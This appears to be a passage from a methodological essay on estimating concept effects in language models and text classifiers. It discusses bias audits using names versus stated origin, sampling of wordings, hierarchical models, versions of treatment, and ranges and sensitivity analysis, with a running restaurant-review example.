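Laya ranked North American candidates first and Middle Eastern candidates last when the CV stated their origin. When only the name signalled it, African candidates came first and Middle Eastern candidates second. JEV put African candidates first both times, but the effect fell from 0.37 to 0.11. All these effects are tiny on a 100-point scale. The two signals may also mean different things, since someone with a Middle Eastern name may well have grown up in North America.

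Neither signal had a significant effect on scores from GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6.1 Sol. However, Luna's scores for an unchanged CV had a standard deviation of 4.11 points across runs, compared with 0.50 for JEV. An effect as small as JEV's would be hard to detect in Luna's scores.

In other audits, realizations mostly differ in the size of their effect. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 favoured Black and Hispanic candidates for several specialties when their CVs stated their race, and showed much less racial bias when only a last name indicated it. It also cites earlier work in which stated and implied attributes gave similar results. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) found that all seven models it tested associate words from Straattaal, a variety of Dutch, with the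 names of people from migrant backgrounds. Naming the language varieties and ethnic groups in the prompt raised the bias score by 0.36, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Those labels made the signal more explicit, so part of the increase may come from a stronger signal.

Dialect and names can also lead to different verdicts on racial bias. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), all 19 models rated texts in AAVE as less professional in tone. The gaps in employability ratings between names followed a different pattern, possibly because developers have overcorrected an easily spotted bias. An audit that used only names could therefore clear a model that marks down AAVE. But AAVE also differs from standard English in formality and grammar, so this isn't a clean comparison of two realizations of race.

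Reported reversals don't always replicate. An earlier benchmark found that models favoured minority applicants for charitable aid when rating requests one at a time but penalized some of those applicants when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing, though they couldn't rule out an effect as large as the published one for rankings in lending and triage. Their study varied the question put to the model, not how it signalled race, so it concerns the choice of output more than the choice of realization.

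An average of zero can also hide disagreement between realizations. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tried 80 versions of each CV with different Indian names and found no significant link between surname category and score, though individual scores could diverge sharply. One would expect this if irrelevance held on average but not for every CV. However, the paper found these differences by looking through the results afterwards, and some large differences among 80 versions may arise by chance.

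Even two names from the same group can differ in more than wording. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) asked six models to fill a blank with one of two first names, and the models preferred popular names and names associated with older people. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), two models judged the Hispanic names to belong to foreign-born people in 70% and 100% of ratings, compared with at most 10% for the Black and White names, so the Hispanic names signalled foreign birth as well as ethnicity.

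### Fresh wordings and reused wordings

If realizations disagree, a researcher has to score several to estimate their average effect. Under equal weights, the four lobster complaints have an average effect of −0.25, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4}\left(0.15^2 + 0.10^2 + 0.30^2 + 0.35^2\right)} \approx 0.25$$

The typical error from a single draw is therefore as large as the effect itself. With $K$ independent draws, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{K}$, so 25 draws reduce it to about 0.05. (If these were the only four ways to complain, it would be simpler to score all four. Sampling is necessary when each stands for a kind of complaint with countless members.)

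The number of draws needed depends on $q$. Under the restaurant site's weights, the standard deviation is 0.17, so 12 draws are enough for a standard error of 0.05. But only 5% of those complaints are sarcastic, so more than half of all samples of 12 would contain no sarcastic complaint and would miss any mistake specific to sarcasm.

With a whole dataset, it matters whether every review gets its own wordings or the same ones recur. Suppose the effect of wording $k$ in review $i$ is

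$$e_{ik} = \mu + a_i + b_k + w_{ik}$$

where $\mu$ is the average effect, $a_i$ is how much review $i$ departs from it, $b_k$ is how much wording $k$ departs from it in every review, and $w_{ik}$ is specific to that combination. Let $\sigma_a^2$, $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_w^2$ be their variances. With $n$ reviews and $K$ wordings per review, the variance of the estimated average is

$$\text{fresh wordings:}\quad \frac{\sigma_a^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}{nK} \qquad\qquad \text{reused wordings:}\quad \frac{\sigma_a^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nK}$$

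If the researcher draws new wordings for every review, all the noise from wording shrinks as $nK$ grows. If the researcher uses the same $K$ wordings in every review, the part of the noise that each wording repeats across reviews shrinks only as $K$ grows. The table shows the standard error from wording alone for $\sigma_b = 0.20$ and $\sigma_w = 0.15$, which together give the standard deviation of 0.25 from the lobster example.

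| Reviews | Wordings per review | Texts to score | Fresh wordings | Reused wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.025 | 0.201 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 0.011 | 0.090 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 50,000 | 0.001 | 0.089 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 0.004 | 0.028 |

With five reused wordings, going from 100 reviews to 10,000 barely improves accuracy. Using 50 wordings on 100 reviews is far more accurate and requires a tenth as many scores as using five on 10,000.

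The psychologist Herbert Clark wrote about this problem in 1973, and it became known as the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give the example of a researcher who studies memory for lists of words and wants conclusions that apply to other people and other words. The researcher typically computes one average per participant and then considers only the variation between participants. This treats the words as if they were the only ones of interest and produces too many false positives. In simulations by Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, the false positive rate could be at least ten times the intended rate in extreme cases, so a test meant to give false positives 5% of the time would give them at least half the time. Language materials usually have to be a sample because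 there are too many possible words and sentences to list (Baayen, Davidson and Bates, 2008).

In a study of concept effects, the starting inputs correspond to the participants and the realizations to the words. Suppose a hiring model treats two ethnic groups equally, but individual names shift its scores with a standard deviation of 1 point. If an auditor picks five names for each group, the difference between the group averages has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1/5 + 1/5} = 0.63$ points by chance. If the auditor then tries the ten names on 10,000 CVs, almost any such difference will be significant in a test that allows only for differences between CVs.

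Varying the rest of the prompt doesn't solve this. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024) combined first names with 820 templates that differed in phrasing, job title and the applicant's qualifications. That many templates should nearly eliminate the error from phrasing, but the error from names still depends on the number of names. Tonneau and colleagues used 50 names per combination of race and gender in each list, which helps explain the correlation of 0.99 between lists. This correlation suggests that averages over 50 names are stable, but not that any two names are interchangeable. Ul Haq and colleagues based their significance tests on resampling CVs, so the asterisks for stated origins don't indicate whether another sentence stating the same origin would have had the same effect.

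Treating wordings as fixed is correct when no other wordings matter. If an application form always prints "Gender: female", an auditor needs to test only that line. Reusing the same wordings also helps when comparing two classifiers, because score differences they share, such as those due to dose, cancel out.

Fresh edits may still not be independent if the same people write many of them. CEBaB's edits come from 183 workers, and a strong personal style would make one worker's edits resemble each other. Abraham and colleagues tested whether RoBERTa could tell which of the five most prolific workers had written a text. It was right 27% of the time, compared with 16% for random guessing. But on a measure that weights each worker equally, it scored 0.16 and random guessing scored 0.15, so personal style seems to be a minor problem in CEBaB.

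A researcher could plan a study by scoring a small grid, such as 20 wordings in each of 20 reviews, and estimating the variances from it. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* gives methods for choosing sample sizes when every participant responds to the same sample of stimuli.

### Pooling across concepts

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models' explanations of their answers mention the concepts that actually influenced those answers. GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question and, at zero temperature, wrote one edited question for each concept changed or removed. The model being explained then answered each original and edited question 50 times. The paper's statistical model shares information across a dataset, which might seem to compensate for having only one edit per concept change.

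For each edit, they model the probability of an answer $y$ relative to a baseline answer $y_b$:

$$\ln \frac{P(y)}{P(y_b)} = \alpha_y + \beta_y I, \qquad \beta_y \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_C)$$

Here $I$ is 1 for the edited question and 0 for the original. The intercept $\alpha_y$ reflects how common the answer was before the edit, and $\beta_y$ is the effect of the edit. Each concept belongs to a category $C$, such as "identity" or "behaviour", and all edits in a category share $\sigma_C$. If most edits to identity have small effects, $\sigma_C$ is small, and the model pulls a large but uncertain estimate towards zero. The distribution is centred on zero because a concept such as gender may make an answer more likely in one question and less likely in another.

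This approach, called a hierarchical model, accounts for the randomness of the 50 answers and the differences between edits in the same category, but it has no term for wording. Each $\beta_y$ describes the effect of one edited text, and another wording of the same change might have had a different effect. The 90% credible intervals don't include that uncertainty. Collecting 5,000 answers instead of 50 would narrow the intervals, but only around the effect of the text GPT-4o happened to write.

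Matton and colleagues' causal graph includes a variable for everything the concepts leave out, such as style and syntax. They avoid the issue by assuming that a concept can be changed while this variable stays fixed. This assumption is plausible for swapping "man" and "woman", but less so for changing what a person was doing. In their experiment on medical questions, they only removed concepts, which probably leaves less room for different wordings.

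Wording could also make concepts look more influential than they are. Matton and colleagues measure an effect by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a distance between two sets of probabilities that is never negative. Suppose one wording of a concept change raises an answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.7 and another lowers it from 0.5 to 0.3. The average change is zero, but the divergence is 0.08 for either wording. In one of their example questions, some concepts have measured effects of only 0.03. Large effects in either direction also raise the estimate of $\sigma_C$, so the whole category would seem more important.

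Adding wording to the model would be straightforward. GPT-4o could write several versions of each change, and the effect of version $k$ would be $\beta_y + \delta_{yk}$, where $\delta_{yk}$ has its own variance. With only one version of each change, the two terms can't be estimated separately. Judd and colleagues describe the same limitation for participants observed only once in each condition.

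Using several wordings per edit needn't require more answers either. In the experiment on social bias, Matton and colleagues collected 14,900 answers per model to 30 original questions and 268 edited ones. For each edit, they could have used five wordings with ten answers each instead of one wording with 50. The uncertainty from randomness in the model's answers would have stayed about the same, and the variance due to wording would have fallen to a fifth.

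## Alternatives to reporting one average

Scoring more wordings makes an average more precise, but a reader who sees only the average can't tell that some complaints about the lobster lower the score by 0.55 and others raise it. To show this, an analyst has to ask a narrower question or report more than one number, and every way of doing so has a drawback.

### Narrowing the concept

Hernán (2016), in *Does water kill?*, argues that a causal question has no definite answer until researchers describe the treatment in enough detail, and advises refining the question "until no meaningful vagueness remains". His example is the London cholera epidemic of 1854, which John Snow traced to drinking water. "Does drinking water kill?" is too vague, since water from one pump may be deadly and water from another harmless. Lundberg (2019), in *Versions of Treatment*, sets out how to narrow the question,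 first to fresh water, then to a swig of it, and then to a swig from the Broad Street pump between 31 August and 10 September. The final version also rules out rehydration treatment and specifies the alternative as drinking only from other pumps.

The same procedure works on the lobster review:

| Concept value | Effects of the complaints that still qualify |
|---|---|
| The food was bad | −0.55 to +0.10 |
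| The food was bad, stated literally | −0.55 to −0.15 |
| The food was bad but made nobody ill, stated literally | −0.40 to −0.15 |
| The review says "Terrible lobster" | −0.40 |

Only the last row removes the disagreement, but it does so by narrowing the effect to that of a two-word phrase. This effect doesn't show how the model would respond to a mention of bad soup, and it hardly answers the question of how much food affects the model's predictions.

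Lundberg replies to Hernán that some vagueness is unavoidable in social science, even in experiments. A researcher can send everybody the same push notification suggesting a walk, but some will receive it on an iPhone and others on an Android phone. With a classifier, a researcher can remove all the vagueness by quoting the exact text, but the result then applies to very little.

Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, describes a trade-off in choosing how coarsely to define a variable. Total cholesterol includes LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. Two people can have the same total with very different mixtures, so the effect of "medium total cholesterol" is ambiguous even in a trial without confounding. Dong recommends replacing a variable with its components when the ambiguity is too great, but keeping it when the ambiguity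 is within reasonable limits, because coarse variables cover more cases, simplify causal models and are easier to measure.

Splitting cholesterol into LDL and HDL works well because doctors can measure both and care about both. Separating literal complaints from sarcastic ones is similar, since people understand the difference and may want to know that a model doesn't. Splitting reviews by whether they say "terrible" or "awful" would also reduce the ambiguity, but it would answer a question few people have.

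How far to narrow also depends on the outcome. In the appendix to *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework*, VanderWeele (2018) calls an intervention well-defined for a particular outcome and population if each individual has a unique outcome under it or, when outcomes are random, a unique distribution of outcomes. With a cut-off of 0.5, for example, the three literal complaints share the label "negative" but have different scores, so the second row of the table is narrow enough for the label but not for the score. Because the definition allows random outcomes, the analyst can also avoid narrowing by stating how often each wording occurs. The review then has a unique distribution of scores under "the food was bad".

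Pearl denies that a cause needs a well-specified manipulation. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, he treats manipulations as merely convenient ways to learn about causal relations that exist independently of them. As Dong explains, Pearl defines a variable's effect by an ideal intervention that sets that variable and nothing else. People who lose weight by smoking may die sooner than people who lose it by exercising, but on this view smoking has its own effect on survival, separate from the effect of weight.

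That defence doesn't help much with text. Smoking can harm a person without changing their weight, so it makes sense to ask what effect weight has when smoking stays the same. But a classifier's only input is text, so food quality can affect it only through some wording, and nobody can set the concept to "bad" without choosing a wording.

### Effects for each kind of wording

Instead of narrowing the concept to one kind of complaint, an analyst can keep all the kinds and report an effect for each. These are version-specific effects. VanderWeele and Hernán show in their Theorem 1 how to estimate them from existing data. To compare version $k$ of treatment $a$ with version $k^*$ of treatment $a^*$, they use

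$$\mathbb{E}[Y(a,k)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(a^*,k^*)] = \sum_l \big\{\mathbb{E}[Y \mid a,k,l] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid a^*,k^*,l]\big\}\Pr(l)$$

where $l$ again stands for confounders such as how ill a patient was. The two treatments may be the same, in which case the formula compares two surgeons.

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are seriously ill. Surgeon 1 saves 60% of the seriously ill patients and 90% of the others, while surgeon 2 saves 50% and 80%. But 80% of surgeon 1's patients are seriously ill, compared with 20% of surgeon 2's. The raw survival rates are 66% for surgeon 1 and 74% for surgeon 2, so the better surgeon looks worse. The theorem compares the surgeons among equally ill patients and weights the two groups equally, which gives 75% for surgeon 1 and 65% for surgeon 2.

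The formula is valid only if patients with the same $l$ are comparable whichever treatment and version they received. The hospital must also have recorded who operated, and each surgeon must have treated some patients of each type. Unlike the formula for the overall effect of surgery, this one doesn't require data on patients' health plans.

With a classifier, the analyst can write a blunt, a mild, a severe and a sarcastic complaint into every review and score each version. All four kinds start from the same reviews, so no adjustment is needed, and the effect of a kind is the average of its score differences. A few reviews may not allow every kind. For example, a review that says the diner sent the lobster back untouched can't also say that the lobster made the diner ill. VanderWeele and Hernán restrict the comparison to people for whom both versions are possible, and an analyst can do the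 same with reviews.

Readers can use version-specific effects to calculate an average for their own customers, who may write differently from those studied. If 70% of the complaints on a delivery app are blunt, 20% mild and 10% severe, the app's owner can multiply these shares by the published effects and add the results to get an average effect of −0.365, without running the model. Version-specific effects can also reveal a problem too rare to show up in an average, and VanderWeele and Hernán recommend them for this reason.

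The main drawback is the number of texts. Four kinds with 20 wordings each require 80 edits per review if every review gets all of them, and annotators have to check each edit. The effect of each kind is also still an average over wordings, though probably over more similar ones.

### Ranges and worst cases

An analyst who can't defend any set of weights can report the smallest and largest effects among the accepted wordings. For the lobster review, these are −0.55 and +0.10. Finding them requires no estimate of how often people are sarcastic, and every weighted average of the effects for these four complaints lies between them.

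But the range depends entirely on its two most extreme scores, however rare the wordings that produce them. Without the sarcastic complaint, which makes up 5% of the restaurant site's complaints, the range would be −0.55 to −0.15, and the analyst could say that bad food always lowers the score. Suppose somebody finds a fifth wording that annotators accept, which scores 0.90 and appears in one complaint in 10,000. The upper end of the range would rise from +0.10 to +0.30, while the site's average would move by less than 0.0001. So two teams that accept nearly the same texts can report very different ranges.

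Adding a wording can widen the range of estimated effects but never narrow it, so a team that tries 1,000 wordings will usually make a model look less reliable than a team that tries ten. Analysts therefore have to report how many wordings they tried and how they found them. If the model samples its answers, chance widens the range further. For example, if 100 wordings all have the same true effect and each estimate has a standard error of 0.02, the estimates would typically span about 0.10.

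Leaving out the tails makes the range more stable. The middle 80% of the restaurant site's complaints have effects from −0.55 to −0.15, and a wording that one person in 10,000 uses could not change that range. Finding the middle 80% requires the weights that the analyst was trying to avoid, although the answer now depends on them less.

For a collection of reviews, the analyst must also decide whether every review gets the same kind of wording. If the lobster and soup reviews must share one kind, their average effect is the same with either kind, so the range has zero width. If the wording may differ between the two reviews, the average effect ranges from −0.40 to −0.15. Someone worried about customers who tailor their words to fool the model needs this wider range.

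Reporting the worst effect also requires choosing which direction counts as worst. A company that uses the classifier to find unhappy diners should worry most about the +0.10, because the classifier treated a complaint as praise. But a restaurant owner whose ranking depends on the score may care more about the −0.55.

### Testing for an effect under every version

*Causal inference with two versions of treatment* (Hasegawa, Deshpande and colleagues, 2017) considers versions that researchers can tell apart but expect to work alike, such as branded Advil and generic ibuprofen. Researchers want a single main comparison that uses everyone in the study, along with some protection in case the versions differ.

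Their example is a study of whether playing American football in high school harms memory later in life. It compares 591 men who played in Wisconsin in the 1950s with 1,290 who played neither football nor another contact sport. "Not playing football" has two versions, because some of the second group played a sport such as baseball and others played none. The outcome is how many of ten words a man could remember after a delay.

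Hasegawa and colleagues always report two 95% intervals. The main interval compares the football players with all the other men and assumes that the two versions have the same effect. The second interval stretches far enough to cover the main interval and the separate intervals for each version. The main interval runs from −0.308 to 0.099 words and the second from −0.357 to 0.219. Both include zero, and both exclude an effect of half a word, which is the average decline between the ages of 65 and 72. Treating the versions as one therefore made little difference here. (Both intervals assume that, among similar men, chance decided who played football.)

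The intervals don't need to be widened, even though the analysis involves three comparisons. Suppose the two versions have different effects. The second interval can start above the smaller effect only if the separate interval for that version does too, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. Likewise, it can end below the larger effect only if that version's separate interval does, which also happens at most 2.5% of the time. The second interval therefore covers both effects at least 95% of the time. If the effects are equal, it covers the common effect whenever the main interval does.

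An analyst can use the same reasoning to test whether a concept lowers the score under every kind of wording. The analyst tests each kind separately and claims a reduction under all of them only if every test finds one. If the claim is false, the concept does not lower the score under at least one kind, and the test for that kind wrongly found a reduction. The risk of this is no greater than the error rate of a single test, however many kinds there are.

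Suppose an analyst puts a blunt and a mild complaint into each of 100 reviews, with these invented results:

| Wording | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | −0.30 | −0.35 to −0.25 |
| Mild | −0.08 | −0.13 to −0.03 |
| Both together | −0.19 | −0.23 to −0.15 |

The wider interval, −0.35 to −0.03, excludes zero, so the analyst can claim that both kinds lower the score on average. Hasegawa and colleagues assume that a version changes everybody's outcome by the same amount. That is unrealistic for reviews, but their argument for the wider interval also works for average effects if each separate interval is valid.

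The drawback is that the combined test often misses real effects. If every kind lowers the score and each kind's test has an 80% chance of detecting this, four independent tests will all succeed only 41% of the time, and ten will all succeed only 11% of the time. Failing the combined test is therefore weak evidence that some kind has no effect.

The main interval works best when the versions have similar effects. In simulations, Hasegawa and colleagues compared it with an F-test, which tests for any difference among the groups. When both versions had the same modest effect, the main interval detected it 61% of the time and the F-test 49%. When one version's effect was only a quarter of the other's, the main interval's rate fell to 27% and the F-test's rose to 55%. Wordings as different as the four lobster complaints are closer to this case of unequal effects, and an analyst who already expects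 them to differ should report each kind separately.

Tests aren't necessary for the lobster review alone. The classifier gives each text a fixed score, and the +0.10 shows that not every wording of bad food lowers the score. Tests become useful when the analyst wants to draw conclusions about reviews or wordings outside the sample.

### Sensitivity analysis

Sometimes researchers don't know which versions people received or what those versions did. Knaeble and colleagues offer a way to calculate how far hidden versions could change a conclusion. Their method compares what happens when a treatment arises naturally with what happens when somebody imposes it. For person $i$, let $r_{i|1}$ be the chance of a good outcome if the treatment arises naturally, and let $r_i(1)$ be the chance if somebody imposes it. Define $r_{i|0}$ and $r_i(0)$ in the same way for no treatment. The two average effects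 are then

$$\psi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(r_{i|1} - r_{i|0}\big), \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(r_i(1) - r_i(0)\big)$$

Researchers want $\tau$, the effect of imposing the treatment. The data don't even determine $\psi$, because the people who tend to get the treatment may have had better prospects anyway. To limit this ordinary confounding, the parameter $f$ caps how much people's chances of treatment vary, and $g$ caps how much their overall chances of a good outcome vary. An optimization finds $L$ and $U$, the lowest and highest values of $\psi$ that fit the data.

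A third parameter, $K = \psi - \tau$, measures the bias that remains because natural and imposed treatments differ. The final result is

$$L - K \le \tau \le U - K$$

In their golf example, half of the golfers use a putter for the second shot. Of these, 10% finish the hole in two shots or fewer, compared with 1% of those who use an iron. Knaeble and colleagues assume that differences between golfers account for half of the variation in the choice of club and half of the variation in success. This gives $f = 0.125$ and $g \approx 0.03$, which put $\psi$ between 0.05 and 0.43, so differences between golfers can't explain the whole association. But golfers mostly putt when the ball is already near the hole, so Knaeble and colleagues consider it plausible that $K$ is at least 0.05. Subtracting 0.05 brings the lower limit to zero, so putting may not help at all.

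The value of $K$ comes from judgement, and even a randomized trial doesn't guarantee that $K$ is zero. Randomization makes $f$ zero in a large trial, so $L$ and $U$ are equal. But participants who know they received a vaccine may wash their hands less, and the comparison will then include the effect of less handwashing.

Most of this analysis is unnecessary for a classifier that researchers can still run. If they edit every review, there is no ordinary confounding for $f$ and $g$ to limit. They can also measure $K$ if they have samples of both kinds of wording, which avoids the uncertainty that guessing it would add. In the example with calm and irritable reviewers, the effect was −0.35 with the reviewers' own wordings and −0.47 with those of the harsher hired editors. If the editors' wording is the imposed treatment, $K$ is $-0.35 - (-0.47) = 0.12$.

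The idea remains useful when nobody can score the relevant texts, for instance because customers haven't written them yet. Suppose a company estimates an effect of −0.32 from the restaurant site's current complaints and expects up to 20% of them to change to another of the four kinds. By the bound on averages, the effect can move by at most 0.20 × 0.65 = 0.13, so it would stay between −0.45 and −0.19. The company can also judge whether sarcasm is ever likely to reach the 60% or more needed to cancel the effect, which may be easier than choosing a value of $K$.

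### A report on the lobster review

A full report for the running example could fit in a short table. The scores, shares and annotators are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Starting review | "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter," with a positive score of 0.60 |
| Concept change | Food quality from positive to negative |
| Membership rule | At least four of five annotators, who don't see the scores, agree that the new text says the food was bad and says the same as before about the decor and the waiter |
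| Distribution for bad food | 50% blunt, 30% mild, 15% severe and 5% sarcastic, as on the restaurant site |
| Distribution for good food | Always the original review |
| Average effect | −0.32 |
| Spread | Standard deviation 0.17, range −0.55 to +0.10 |
| Effect by kind | Blunt −0.40, mild −0.15, severe −0.55, sarcastic +0.10 |
| Average under other distributions | −0.25 with equal weights, +0.025 on the sarcastic forum |
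| Wordings scored | One of each kind |

For readers who want a single sentence, the analyst could write: "When reviewers on this site complain about the food, this review's score falls by 0.32 on average, but the one complaint in twenty that is sarcastic raises it by 0.10."

As the last row of the table shows, each kind is represented by a single text. "Terrible lobster" may not be typical of blunt complaints, and the table does not show how much other blunt complaints would differ from it. In a study of many reviews, the analyst would score several wordings of each kind and give every effect an interval that accounts for the choice of both reviews and wordings. The analyst would also publish the texts with their scores so that others could apply a different membership rule or different weights.
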